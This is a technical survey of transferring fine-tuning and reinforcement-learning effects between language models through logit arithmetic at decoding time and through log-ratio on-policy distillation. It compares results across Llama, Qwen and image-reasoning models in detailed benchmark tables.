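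The prompts also complicate the TruthfulQA results. The chat model received a system prompt telling it to be honest and avoid false information, both when it ran alone and when it was part of a transplant, but the base models did not. The logit difference therefore included the effect of this instruction as well as the effect of tuning, whereas the derivation assumes that both source models receive the same prompt. Liu and colleagues report that the instruction improved the chat models' results dramatically.

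GSM8K is probably the most informative of the five benchmarks, because scores rise steadily with model size and leave room for improvement. Transplanting the small pair's log-ratio closed 77% of the gap to direct tuning for the 13-billion-parameter model and 53% for the 70-billion-parameter one. At the larger size, the directly tuned model was much better at arithmetic problems than the model using the transplant.

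### Code, single tasks and recent news

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other kinds of tuning. For code, the tuned source model was Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on large amounts of code. For trivia and math, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on the training questions of TriviaQA and GSM8K. None of this is preference tuning, so the reward-based theory applies only loosely. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter target. The code scores are the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

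| Benchmark | 70B base | 7B tuned | Transplant | 70B tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval (code) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| DS-1000 (code) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |

On code, the transplant was barely better than the small code model on one benchmark and worse on the other. With the 13-billion-parameter target, it was worse on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale doesn't help a model that has already specialized in code. But the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter code model beat the 7-billion-parameter one by 20 points on CodexEval, so a larger model did help when it was trained on code. It's more likely that the small model's log-ratio couldn't convey what the large model would have learned from so much new material.

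On trivia, by contrast, the large base model already contained many of the answers and mainly lacked the expected answer format, which the small model's tuning could supply. The GSM8K transplant also reproduced the format of the training data. Over 99.7% of its solutions put the final answer after four hash marks, a convention that only the small tuned model had learned.

The last experiment used GPT-3.5, whose weights were private. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about recent news, which are answered with a single letter. They retrieved ten articles for each question and trained Llama 2 7B on them, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the tuned Llama model's log-ratio raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, a small but statistically significant gain over 3,531 questions.

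Each answer was one token long, so the per-token decoder introduced no error here. To save computation, the researchers trained on articles found by searching for the test questions themselves. The result is therefore an optimistic estimate of what training on general news would achieve. There was no directly tuned GPT-3.5 to compare with.

### Reasoning learned by reinforcement learning

In 2025, several groups tried transplanting the effects of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made the closest comparison with direct training. It used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and versions of the same models from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which applied reinforcement learning to base models without supervised fine-tuning first. Each source pair's log-ratio therefore came from a single training stage with a checkable reward,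 which fits the theory more closely than a chat model's mixture of stages.

The benchmarks were six sets of math problems, from grade-school to competition level. The "recovery rate" that Ouyang and colleagues reported is the gap closed. The table gives their averages over the six benchmarks. The last column gives the same measure for the small trained model alone, calculated from its published scores.

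| Target | Source pair | Gap closed, transplant | Gap closed, small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 14B | 85% | 65% |
| 32B | 7B | 63% | 30% |
| 14B | 7B | 84% | 69% |

Much of the result again came from the small trained models, but transplanting added more than it did for Llama 2. With the 7-billion-parameter pair and the 32-billion-parameter target, it doubled the share of the gap that was closed. In all three combinations, the transplant beat the small trained model on all six benchmarks.

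Some individual figures are less reliable than the averages. The base models were scored on a single attempt per problem, and the AIME 2024 math competition has only 30 problems. The 14-billion-parameter base model solved two of them, and its transplant closed 123% of the gap on this test. One more correct answer from the base model would have changed that percentage considerably.

A smaller source pair, with 1.5 billion parameters, closed much less of the gap. On MATH-500 with the 32-billion-parameter target, it closed 40%, compared with 82% for the 7-billion-parameter pair and 95% for the 14-billion-parameter pair. Size may not be the only reason, because the prompt in these tests differed from the one the smallest model was trained on.

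Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a transplant between two models works better when their log-ratios are more similar. They took 50 solutions written by the trained 32-billion-parameter model and computed each pair's logit differences at every token. To compare two pairs, they averaged the cosine similarity of these differences, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Pairs with more similar differences had higher recovery rates.

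The theory predicts this, since a transplant substitutes one pair's log-ratio for another's. However, the comparison covers only a few combinations of models, and the more similar pairs were also closer in size. The measure also changes when a constant is added to every logit, so part of the measured similarity may be unrelated to behavior.

Besides measuring average accuracy, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models several attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. By this measure, the transplanted model matched or beat the directly trained 32-billion-parameter model on all six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts help less. The transplanted model kept more of the base model's variety, which made it better for some purposes but a less faithful copy of the directly trained model.

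Two further tests had no directly trained model for comparison. Adding the log-ratio of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 pair to the 70-billion-parameter base model raised its GSM8K score from 56.1% to 82.2%, but its score on the harder OlympiadBench rose only from 5.9% to 7.1%. Doing the same with a 7-billion-parameter pair trained on programming raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on three coding benchmarks from 62.1% to 66.5%.

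### Very small source models

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model could make a 32-billion-parameter model reason at length, checking its work and trying other approaches. They called their method ThinkLogit and used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the tuned source model and Qwen2.5-32B as the target. DeepSeek had made the source model by supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by its large reasoning model R1, so this experiment tests a transplant of imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning.

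Over six benchmarks in math, science and coding, the target averaged 35.0% and the small reasoning model 33.1%. The transplant averaged 42.5%, higher than either. DeepSeek had also trained the 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions with the same recipe, and that version averaged 60.2%, so the transplant closed 30% of the gap between it and the target. Zhang and colleagues also report a figure of 45%, but they calculate it against s1.1-32B, a weaker model that other researchers had trained on 1,000 examples.

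Using a larger source model, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.6% to 35.8%. This closed 68% of the gap, compared with 25% for the smaller source model. The comparison doesn't include the 7-billion-parameter model's own score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from combining it with the larger model.

Two simpler methods of making the target reason longer did lengthen its responses, but they were generally less accurate than the transplant and sometimes less accurate than the unmodified target. One replaced the model's signal to stop with the word "Wait", and the other put a long worked solution in the prompt.

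Zhang and colleagues describe some failures in which the target model seems to have learned to produce long reasoning but not to use it. In one geometry problem, the target set up the equations correctly but missed the idea needed to solve them. It then repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering the scaling factor when the text starts to repeat itself.

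They also tried adapting the small model to its target. They collected math problems that only one of the two models had solved, and used DPO to train the small model to prefer the correct solution, whichever model had written it. This raised the average on the four math benchmarks by about 4% in relative terms but lowered the coding score from 54.1% to 52.4%. The adapted log-ratio no longer represents the original tuning, so better scores here don't measure how well a transplant imitates retraining.

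Only two of the experiments used source models trained by reinforcement learning. The log-ratio from a model trained on a single math problem raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025. The log-ratio from DeepScaleR-1.5B raised the 32-billion-parameter R1 model's accuracy on the same tests from 45.8% to 47.5% and from 35.0% to 37.9%. Each test had 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so each gain is four to seven more correct answers out of 240. The large models were not trained this way themselves, so it is unknown how much of the gain from direct training the transplant achieves.

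### Models that reason about images

*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) transplanted the effects of reinforcement learning from small models that answer questions about images to larger ones. The larger models, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 and 72 billion parameters, could already follow instructions, and they matched or beat the small trained models on nearly every benchmark. A transplant could therefore score well only by combining the strengths of both models, which avoids the problem that made the Llama 2 results hard to interpret.

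VL-Rethinker, one of the source models, has 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions, all trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy for the largest target model, with the scaling factor set to 0.5.

| Benchmark | 72B target | 7B trained | Transplant | 72B trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.8 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 80.3 | 60% |
| MathVerse | 55.1 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 61.7 | 53% |
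| MathVision | 38.1 | 32.3 | 39.5 | 43.9 | 24% |
| R1-Onevision-Bench | 52.0 | 47.2 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 41% |
| MMMU | 68.0 | 56.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 63% |

The transplant closed between a quarter and three-fifths of the gap on the first four benchmarks, which test mathematical and other reasoning. MMMU depends more on knowledge, and direct training changed its score by only 0.8 points, so 63% of that gap is half a point.

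For the 32-billion-parameter target, direct training raised scores on the reasoning benchmarks by only 1.4 to 4.1 points and lowered MMMU by 1.9. Gaps this small make the percentage closed by the transplant erratic. It was 38% on MathVision and 221% on R1-Onevision-Bench. Xiao and colleagues tried another source model, OpenVLThinker-7B, whose log-ratio raised the target's MathVision accuracy from 38.4% to 40.8%, slightly above the directly trained model's 40.5%. OpenVLThinker's own accuracy was only 25.3%, so the improvement can't have come from copying its answers. But the same log-ratio lowered the 72-billion-parameter target's MathVision accuracy from 38.1% to 36.2%.

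In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on questions about the positions of objects, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, and transplanted each result into a 7-billion-parameter model. Without a transplant, the larger model scored 62.7% on a test of such questions. The log-ratio from reinforcement learning raised its score to 66.3%, while the one from supervised fine-tuning left it almost unchanged at 62.5%. They present this as an advantage of reinforcement learning for transplants.

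Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model directly gave a score of 63.4%, so supervised fine-tuning barely improved the larger model's overall score, whether done directly or by transplant. The two methods changed different abilities, however. Direct fine-tuning raised accuracy on judging depth from 60.3% to 70.8% but lowered accuracy on judging distance from 48.0% to 45.0%. The transplant raised depth accuracy to 61.5% and distance accuracy to 51.5%. The reinforcement learning result had no directly trained counterpart.

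### Choosing the scaling factor

The theory implies a scaling factor of 1 for a transplant if the source and target would have been trained with the same regularization strength. In benchmark tests, the best value has varied. Zhang and colleagues found that 1 worked best for ThinkLogit. Ouyang and colleagues got their highest accuracy on MATH-500 at 0.5, but values from 0.3 to 1.5 worked reasonably well. They used 1 for their main results.

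The best factor also depends on the quality being measured. Liu and colleagues varied the factor from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA. The share of true answers kept rising, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning made the model decline more questions.

Xiao and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0.1 to 1.5 with the 32-billion-parameter image model. Factors up to 1 generally improved accuracy. With the best factor for each benchmark, the VL-Rethinker transplant scored 40.3% on MathVision and 57.2% on MathVerse, close to the directly trained model's 40.5% and 56.9%. This comparison favors the transplant because the researchers chose those factors using the test scores. As the factor approached 1.5, accuracy fell to around that of the small trained model. The researchers interpret that model as the limit of an infinite factor. Under the formula, however,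 as the factor grows without bound, the decoder picks whichever token has the largest log-ratio, even if all three models give it a low probability.

*AlignGraft* (September 2026) applies transplants to image generators, where quality also improves with the scaling factor up to a point and then declines.

The factor with the highest benchmark score is not necessarily the one that best imitates retraining. Reinforcement learning can itself go too far and lower benchmark scores, so the closest match to a retrained model might score below the peak. Finding that match would require comparing the probabilities of responses, which these tests did not do.

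### The cost of three models

Liu and colleagues found that when a transplant's three models run one after another, generation takes about 2.4 times as long as with the directly tuned model for the 13-billion-parameter target, and 1.5 times as long for the 70-billion-parameter one. Running the models at the same time on separate processors removes most of the delay but requires more hardware. Xiao and colleagues built an efficient parallel version for eight processors, which finished a benchmark in 501 seconds. A directly trained 32-billion-parameter model took 451 seconds, and a simple implementation of the transplant took more than five hours.

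Mitchell and colleagues reduced the cost with speculative decoding, a technique that lets a small model write ahead while a larger one checks its work. For a transplant, it works as follows:

1. The small tuned model writes a block of several tokens.
2. The large and small base models each process the whole block in one pass, which takes much less time than generating the tokens one by one.
3. The decoder combines the three models' scores at every position and samples from the result.
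4. It keeps the small model's tokens up to the first disagreement, inserts its own token there, and starts a new block.

Speculative decoding produces the same output as the ordinary decoder. It saves time because tuning and scale change only a minority of token choices, so most of the tokens proposed by the small tuned model are correct. With blocks of eight tokens, a transplant from Llama 2 7B to 70B produced 15.1 tokens per second on ELI5 prompts, about 2.5 times the ordinary decoder's 6.1. The 70B model alone produced 9.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding, which could speed up that model too.

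Chijiwa and colleagues removed one of the three models by changing how the tuning is done. In Portable Reward Tuning, developers leave the small base model unchanged and train a second network, the reward model. At each step, they add the reward model's scores to the base model's log-probabilities and apply the softmax. They use the usual training objective of making the correct next token more likely. The reward model learns the log-ratio directly, up to a constant, whereas a transplant computes it from two models. To tune a different base model, developers add the reward model's scores to that model's log-probabilities.

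They tested this on image classifiers and on language models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, including transfers to larger models and to newer versions. On GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the method was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning and used less memory and time at each step. Training takes slightly longer than ordinary fine-tuning. The main drawback is that the method can't use the many pairs of base and tuned models that already exist, so developers must plan for it. Since the reward model learns from one particular base model, there is also no more reason to think it represents what a larger model would have learned than to think an ordinary log-ratio does.

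### Models with different vocabularies

Subtracting and adding logits requires all three models to have the same vocabulary, which usually limits transplants to a single model family. Zhang and colleagues avoided this requirement by matching each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. The matches are approximate, but they allowed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to guide three large models from other developers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose for all three, by up to 25.9 points.

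*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* describes a more principled solution, which makes every model predict the next byte instead of the next token. All text on a computer consists of bytes, with one byte for most English characters. Several token sequences may be consistent with the text so far, since the last token can extend beyond it. The method tracks these sequences, groups them by the next byte each would produce, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Models with different vocabularies then give probabilities for the same 256 possible bytes, and the decoder can combine them as before.

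This preserves each model's own distribution almost exactly, but the transplant is still approximate. The decoder now normalizes after every byte, which departs further from normalizing once over whole responses. It is also slower, because an average token of English text covers about four and a half characters, which the decoder now produces one byte at a time.

This method was tested by adding the log-ratio of a pair of 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models to the base model Llama 3.1 8B. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table are length-corrected win rates. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

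| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 2 1B tuned | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

On GSM8K and MMLU, the transplant was more than 20 points better than either model alone. The base model was given worked examples for GSM8K and already solved over half the problems, so learning to answer questions can't explain most of the gain there. On AlpacaEval, the transplant was no better than the small tuned model, despite the extra 7 billion parameters.

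The experiment doesn't include a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained directly with Olmo 2's recipe, which would be needed to measure how closely the transplant imitates direct tuning. Meta's own chat version would be a poor substitute, because Meta tuned it with different data and methods.

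## Training a model on another pair's log-ratio

A transplant at decoding time leaves the target model unchanged, so generating each token requires running the target model and both source models. Developers can avoid this by training the target model with the source pair's log-ratio as its reward. They then need the source pair only during training, and users run only the target model.

In an early version of this, *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) compared a small model before and after preference tuning, then trained a larger model to change its own probabilities in the same way. This raised the win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on Arena-Hard from 39.70% to 49.60%, but that of an untuned base model only from 7.70% to 9.30%. In 2026, several groups combined the idea with on-policy distillation.

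### Distillation as reinforcement learning

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the target model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a single teacher model computes the probability of each token in it. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the target $\pi$ and the teacher $\pi_T$, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_T(y \mid x)$ over the target's responses.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that this is a special case of the RLHF objective. Minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing its negative. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, for any third model, splits the negative into two terms:

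$$-\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The right-hand side is a reward minus a KL penalty. The reward is the log-ratio between the teacher and the reference model, and $\beta$ is 1. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ appears in both terms and cancels, so the ideal solution is the teacher for any reference model.

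Multiplying the reward by a scaling factor $\lambda$ breaks this cancellation. The ideal solution becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_T^{\,\lambda}$ up to normalization, which is the rescaled model. ExOPD, which Yang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, is this method with $\lambda$ above 1. Another option is to take the log-ratio from a separate source pair and apply the penalty to the target model's own starting point:

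$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{target}}\right)$$

The ideal solution is then $\pi_{\mathrm{target}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\lambda}$, which is the transplant. Direct-OPD, from July 2026, works this way.

An early token affects everything after it, so exact training would credit it with the log-ratios of later tokens too. Most implementations credit each token only with its own. This shortcut doesn't change the ideal solution of ordinary distillation, because a model that matches the teacher at every token also matches it on whole responses. But in the other two cases, the shortcut leads to the distribution of the per-token decoder. In the earlier example of a response that begins with A or B, training with the shortcut at $\lambda = 2$ would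 leave the probability of A at 0.5 instead of the exact 0.735.

### Raising the weight above 1

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, into one specialist in math and another in code, then distilled each specialist back into the original model. At $\lambda = 1$, the resulting students scored about the same as their specialists. The math student averaged 46.5% on four competitions, against 46.0% for its specialist, and the code student averaged 60.8% on three benchmarks, against 61.2%. Values between 0 and 1 gave accuracy and response lengths between those of the original model and the specialist, as the theory of rescaling predicts. At $\lambda = 1.25$, both students scored higher than their specialists, with 48.0% in math and 62.1% in code. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall.

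To check whether the teacher simply needed more training, they continued the math specialist's reinforcement learning for another 100 steps. Its accuracy rose to 46.9%, less than ExOPD reached in 50 steps. This comparison doesn't test the formula's prediction that $\lambda = 1.25$ matches a run with a weaker penalty.

When the teacher was larger than the student, ExOPD worked better with the teacher's own earlier version as the reference model than with the untrained student. The theory suggests this is because the log-ratio between two versions of the teacher contains only the effect of reinforcement learning, while the log-ratio between a large teacher and a small student also includes the effect of size.

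Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) later got much worse results from ExOPD in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, where they used it as a baseline for their method, which extrapolates the change in a model's internal activations. They trained each student with three random seeds. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Student | Before training | Teacher | Distilled, $\lambda = 1$ | Distilled, $\lambda = 1.25$ |
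|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8% | 65.6% | 59.2% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1% | 18.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

ExOPD fell below the teacher every time, and clearly below the untrained student for Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise. Their version estimates the reward from the single token the student sampled, and the noise from the extra reward term grows with $(\lambda - 1)^2$. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the variance of the training signal was 12.6 times as large at $\lambda = 2$ as at $\lambda = 1$.

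Ordinary distillation also left three of the four students worse than they started, so something besides the noise evidently made distillation difficult in this setup. Direct-OPD avoids the noise by averaging the reward over the most likely next tokens at each position, so the signal no longer depends on which token the student sampled.

### A weak source pair and a stronger target

Ordinary distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student. Training on a log-ratio might work without one, since the log-ratio describes what the teacher learned rather than how good it is. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Direct-OPD in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. Their source pair was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning on math. JustRL-1.5B scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 and 37.5% on AIME 2025.

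| Target | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B were already better than the tuned source model on both tests, and both still improved when trained on the log-ratio, by the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 more problems out of 30. Ordinary distillation from JustRL-1.5B instead lowered R1-Distill-7B's score on AIME 2024 to about 50%, close to the teacher's own. So the log-ratio contained something useful that imitating the teacher would have lost.

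A much stronger source pair, based on Nemotron-1.5B, produced gains of about the same size. Training on its log-ratio raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0% on AIME 2024, still below the 61.8% that the pair's *reference* model scored. A log-ratio leaves out the abilities the source model had before tuning, which protects a strong target but gives a weak one less to learn from.

Feng and colleagues also compared Direct-OPD with reinforcement learning run directly on the target model. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps and transferred the result to R1-Distill-7B, then compared this with training R1-Distill-7B directly. From the 600-step checkpoint on, the transferred models scored higher on AIME 2025 than direct training did in comparable time. Training the larger model directly took about 320 hours on 32 GPUs, while training the small model took 160 hours and the transfer took another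 4 hours on 8 GPUs. In another test, transferring 100 steps of training from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B reached 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same as direct training. These comparisons cover a limited number of steps, so a longer direct run might still score higher.

Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response worked better than training on the first 6,000. After 40 steps, the 6,000-token version of Qwen3-1.7B had moved further in the direction of the log-ratio than the 2,000-token version, but it scored lower on the two AIME tests (45.6% against 48.8%). Feng and colleagues suggest that the small models' log-ratio becomes unreliable late in a long response written by another model.

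The best penalty weight also differed between pairs of models, and a higher reward did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Feng and colleagues therefore adjusted the weight during training, within a range corresponding to scaling factors from 0.4 to 2. Because the weight changed, the finished model has no single $\lambda$ and should not be expected to match any particular regularization strength.

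### Which log-ratios are worth transferring

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the widest set of combinations in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-8B on the log-ratios of ten source pairs (they write nine in the text), with $\lambda = 1$ and 80 steps each time. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 18.43% on eight sets of competition problems. The table gives gains in percentage points, and the source pair's gain is the tuned model's score minus the reference model's.

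| Tuned model | Reference model | Source of the difference | Source pair's gain | Target's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 16.23 | 9.78 |
| Qwen3-4B-RL | Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 26.89 | 26.84 |
| Skywork-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 42.14 | 32.23 |
| Qwen3-4B-SFT | Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.21 | 18.19 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 32.97 | 24.63 |
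| Qwen3-4B-RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning and size | 35.79 | 25.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Size | 8.90 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Size | 0.61 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Size | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Labeled as size | 16.64 | 8.23 |

Every log-ratio that came from training on a task helped. Supervised fine-tuning worked as well as reinforcement learning, even though it has no explicit reward or penalty. Wu and colleagues conclude that differences due to model size alone transfer weakly or not at all.

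The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. In two of the size pairs, the larger model was barely better than the smaller one, so there was almost nothing to transfer. The two models in the last pair are nearly the same size and differ mainly in generation. That pair transferred about half of its gain to the target, not far from the 60% that the Qwen3-1.7B pair transferred. That leaves Qwen3-4B against Qwen3-1.7B, which transferred 38% of its gain, and a further pair in an appendix, Qwen3-14B against Qwen3-1.7B, which transferred 30%. The task-trained pairs transferred between 60% and 100%, so gains from size do seem to transfer less well, though only two pairs test this.

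Log-ratios add, so in the row with a mismatched reference, the log-ratio of Qwen3-4B-RL against Qwen3-1.7B is the effect of reinforcement learning on the 4B model plus the difference between the original 4B model and the 1.7B model. These parts raised the target by 26.84 and 3.42 points separately, and by 25.85 together. Including the effect of size neither helped nor did harm here, so developers who lack a model's original checkpoint may be able to use a related one. Using Qwen2.5-3B as the reference gave a larger gain of 29.09 points.

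Using the target itself as the reference reduces the method to ordinary distillation. With Qwen3-4B-RL as the teacher, distillation gave 42.3%, compared with 45.3% for the log-ratio against Qwen3-4B and 44.7% for the teacher.

The gain between two checkpoints of a source model poorly predicted how much their log-ratio would improve the target. Qwen3-4B improved by 4.8 points between steps 100 and 500 of its reinforcement learning, and by 5.4 points between steps 500 and 1,200. The log-ratio from the earlier interval raised the target's score by 9.6 points, and the one from the later interval raised it by 25.0. The second gain may have been so large because late training continues to change the source model in ways that no longer help it much but are still new to the target, which had none of this training.

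Wu and colleagues did not train Qwen3-8B directly, but they report results for direct training of smaller models. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B from 17.8% to 44.7%. Training it on the Qwen3-1.7B pair's log-ratio instead raised it to 31.5%, which closes 51% of the gap. The trained Qwen3-1.7B itself scored 25.2%, which would close 27% of it. Training Qwen3-1.7B on the Qwen3-4B pair's log-ratio raised it to 26.5%, slightly more than its own reinforcement learning did. A small model's log-ratio therefore seems to miss much of what a larger model would learn from reinforcement learning, though training a small model on a larger one's log-ratio can work as well as training it directly.

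### Which targets benefit

A log-ratio that helps one target can fail to help another. The next table shows results of transferring from Qwen3-4B-RL to six targets, with two reference models.

| Target | Before training | With Qwen3-4B as reference | With Qwen2.5-3B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.8% | 44.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
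| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.9% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.8% | 2.2% | 6.5% |

All the Qwen3 targets improved greatly, but the Qwen2.5 targets hardly improved unless the reference came from their own generation. The distance between the target and the reference did not predict success. For example, Qwen3-8B gained most from Qwen2.5-3B, the reference furthest from it.

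In a separate test with the Qwen3-1.7B pair, Wu and colleagues compared the models' most likely tokens. The overlap with the tuned source model's top tokens grew during training for the successful target but not for the Qwen2.5 targets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on the problems it trained on, but its score on new ones stayed near zero, so more training would probably not have helped.

Low starting ability may be part of the reason, because a model that almost never solves a problem produces few good solutions to reinforce. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started only two points below Qwen3-1.7B, which gained 17.6 points from the same log-ratio. The failure also occurs in only one direction, since the log-ratio from Skywork-7B and R1-Distill-7B, both descended from Qwen2.5, transferred well to Qwen3-8B.

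Wu and colleagues take the improvement with Qwen2.5-3B as evidence that a suitable reference can make a failed transfer work. But the improvement was only 5 to 15% of the source pair's gain, and it may have a simpler explanation. In the formula, a reference close to the target nearly cancels it, so the ideal solution is close to the tuned source model. Changing the reference may therefore have made the transplant similar to ordinary distillation. Running ordinary distillation on the same targets would test this.

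The results for code followed the same pattern, with smaller gains. The log-ratio of a Qwen3-4B model trained on code raised Qwen3-8B from 54.2% to 56.4% over three benchmarks, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 29.2% to 22.8%. The log-ratio of R1-Distill-7B against Qwen2.5-Coder-7B raised Qwen3-8B to 63.3%. Both improvements to Qwen3-8B again came from weaker source pairs, whose tuned models scored only 53.0% and 49.4%.

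### When distillation collapses

Even ordinary distillation can fail badly. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

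The problem was visible before training. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by the log-ratio between teacher and student, averaged over tokens. The highest-ranked responses were often long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. A teacher that would rarely start a repetitive passage can still assign high probability to each further repetition once the passage has begun. In a successful run, with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and R1-Distill-1.5B as the student, the same ranking favored short, correct answers.

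Cui and colleagues describe the collapsed run as having converged normally on a bad reward. The training curves did level off, but the run must have settled far from the ideal solution of ordinary distillation, which is the teacher, because the teacher doesn't behave this way. In cases like this, the ideal solution may be a poor guide to the result of real training.

Ignoring responses that hit the length limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned student prevented the collapse and gave 16.4%, though that student was also better to begin with.

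Even in the successful runs, training on the log-ratio appears to have made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. After distillation, R1-Distill-1.5B was much more likely to solve an AIME problem on a single attempt. But when Cui and colleagues gave the original model up to 1,024 attempts and checked the solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the distilled model could solve. The original solved 73 problems at least once, while the models distilled from two different teachers solved 65 and 63.

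### Limiting how far the target moves

ExOPD and Direct-OPD both multiply the log-ratio by a number, so the model moves furthest where the log-ratio is largest, which may be where the log-ratio is least reliable. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) separates the direction of the change from its size. At each token, it gets the direction by combining two log-ratios, the teacher's against its own reference and the teacher's against the untrained student. It then moves the training target beyond the teacher in that direction, up to a fixed KL divergence.

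The KL limit restricts how probable the training goal can make tokens that the teacher almost never uses. Suppose a group of nonsense tokens has a combined probability of one in a million under the teacher. With a KL limit of 1, which Fang and colleagues used in two of their three experiments, the training goal can give that group a probability of at most 12%. Multiplying the log-ratio by a fixed number does not impose such a limit.

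The table shows average accuracy on three math competitions. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Teacher and student | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD | Direct-OPD | D²-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.6% | 32.1% | 34.1% | 47.2% |
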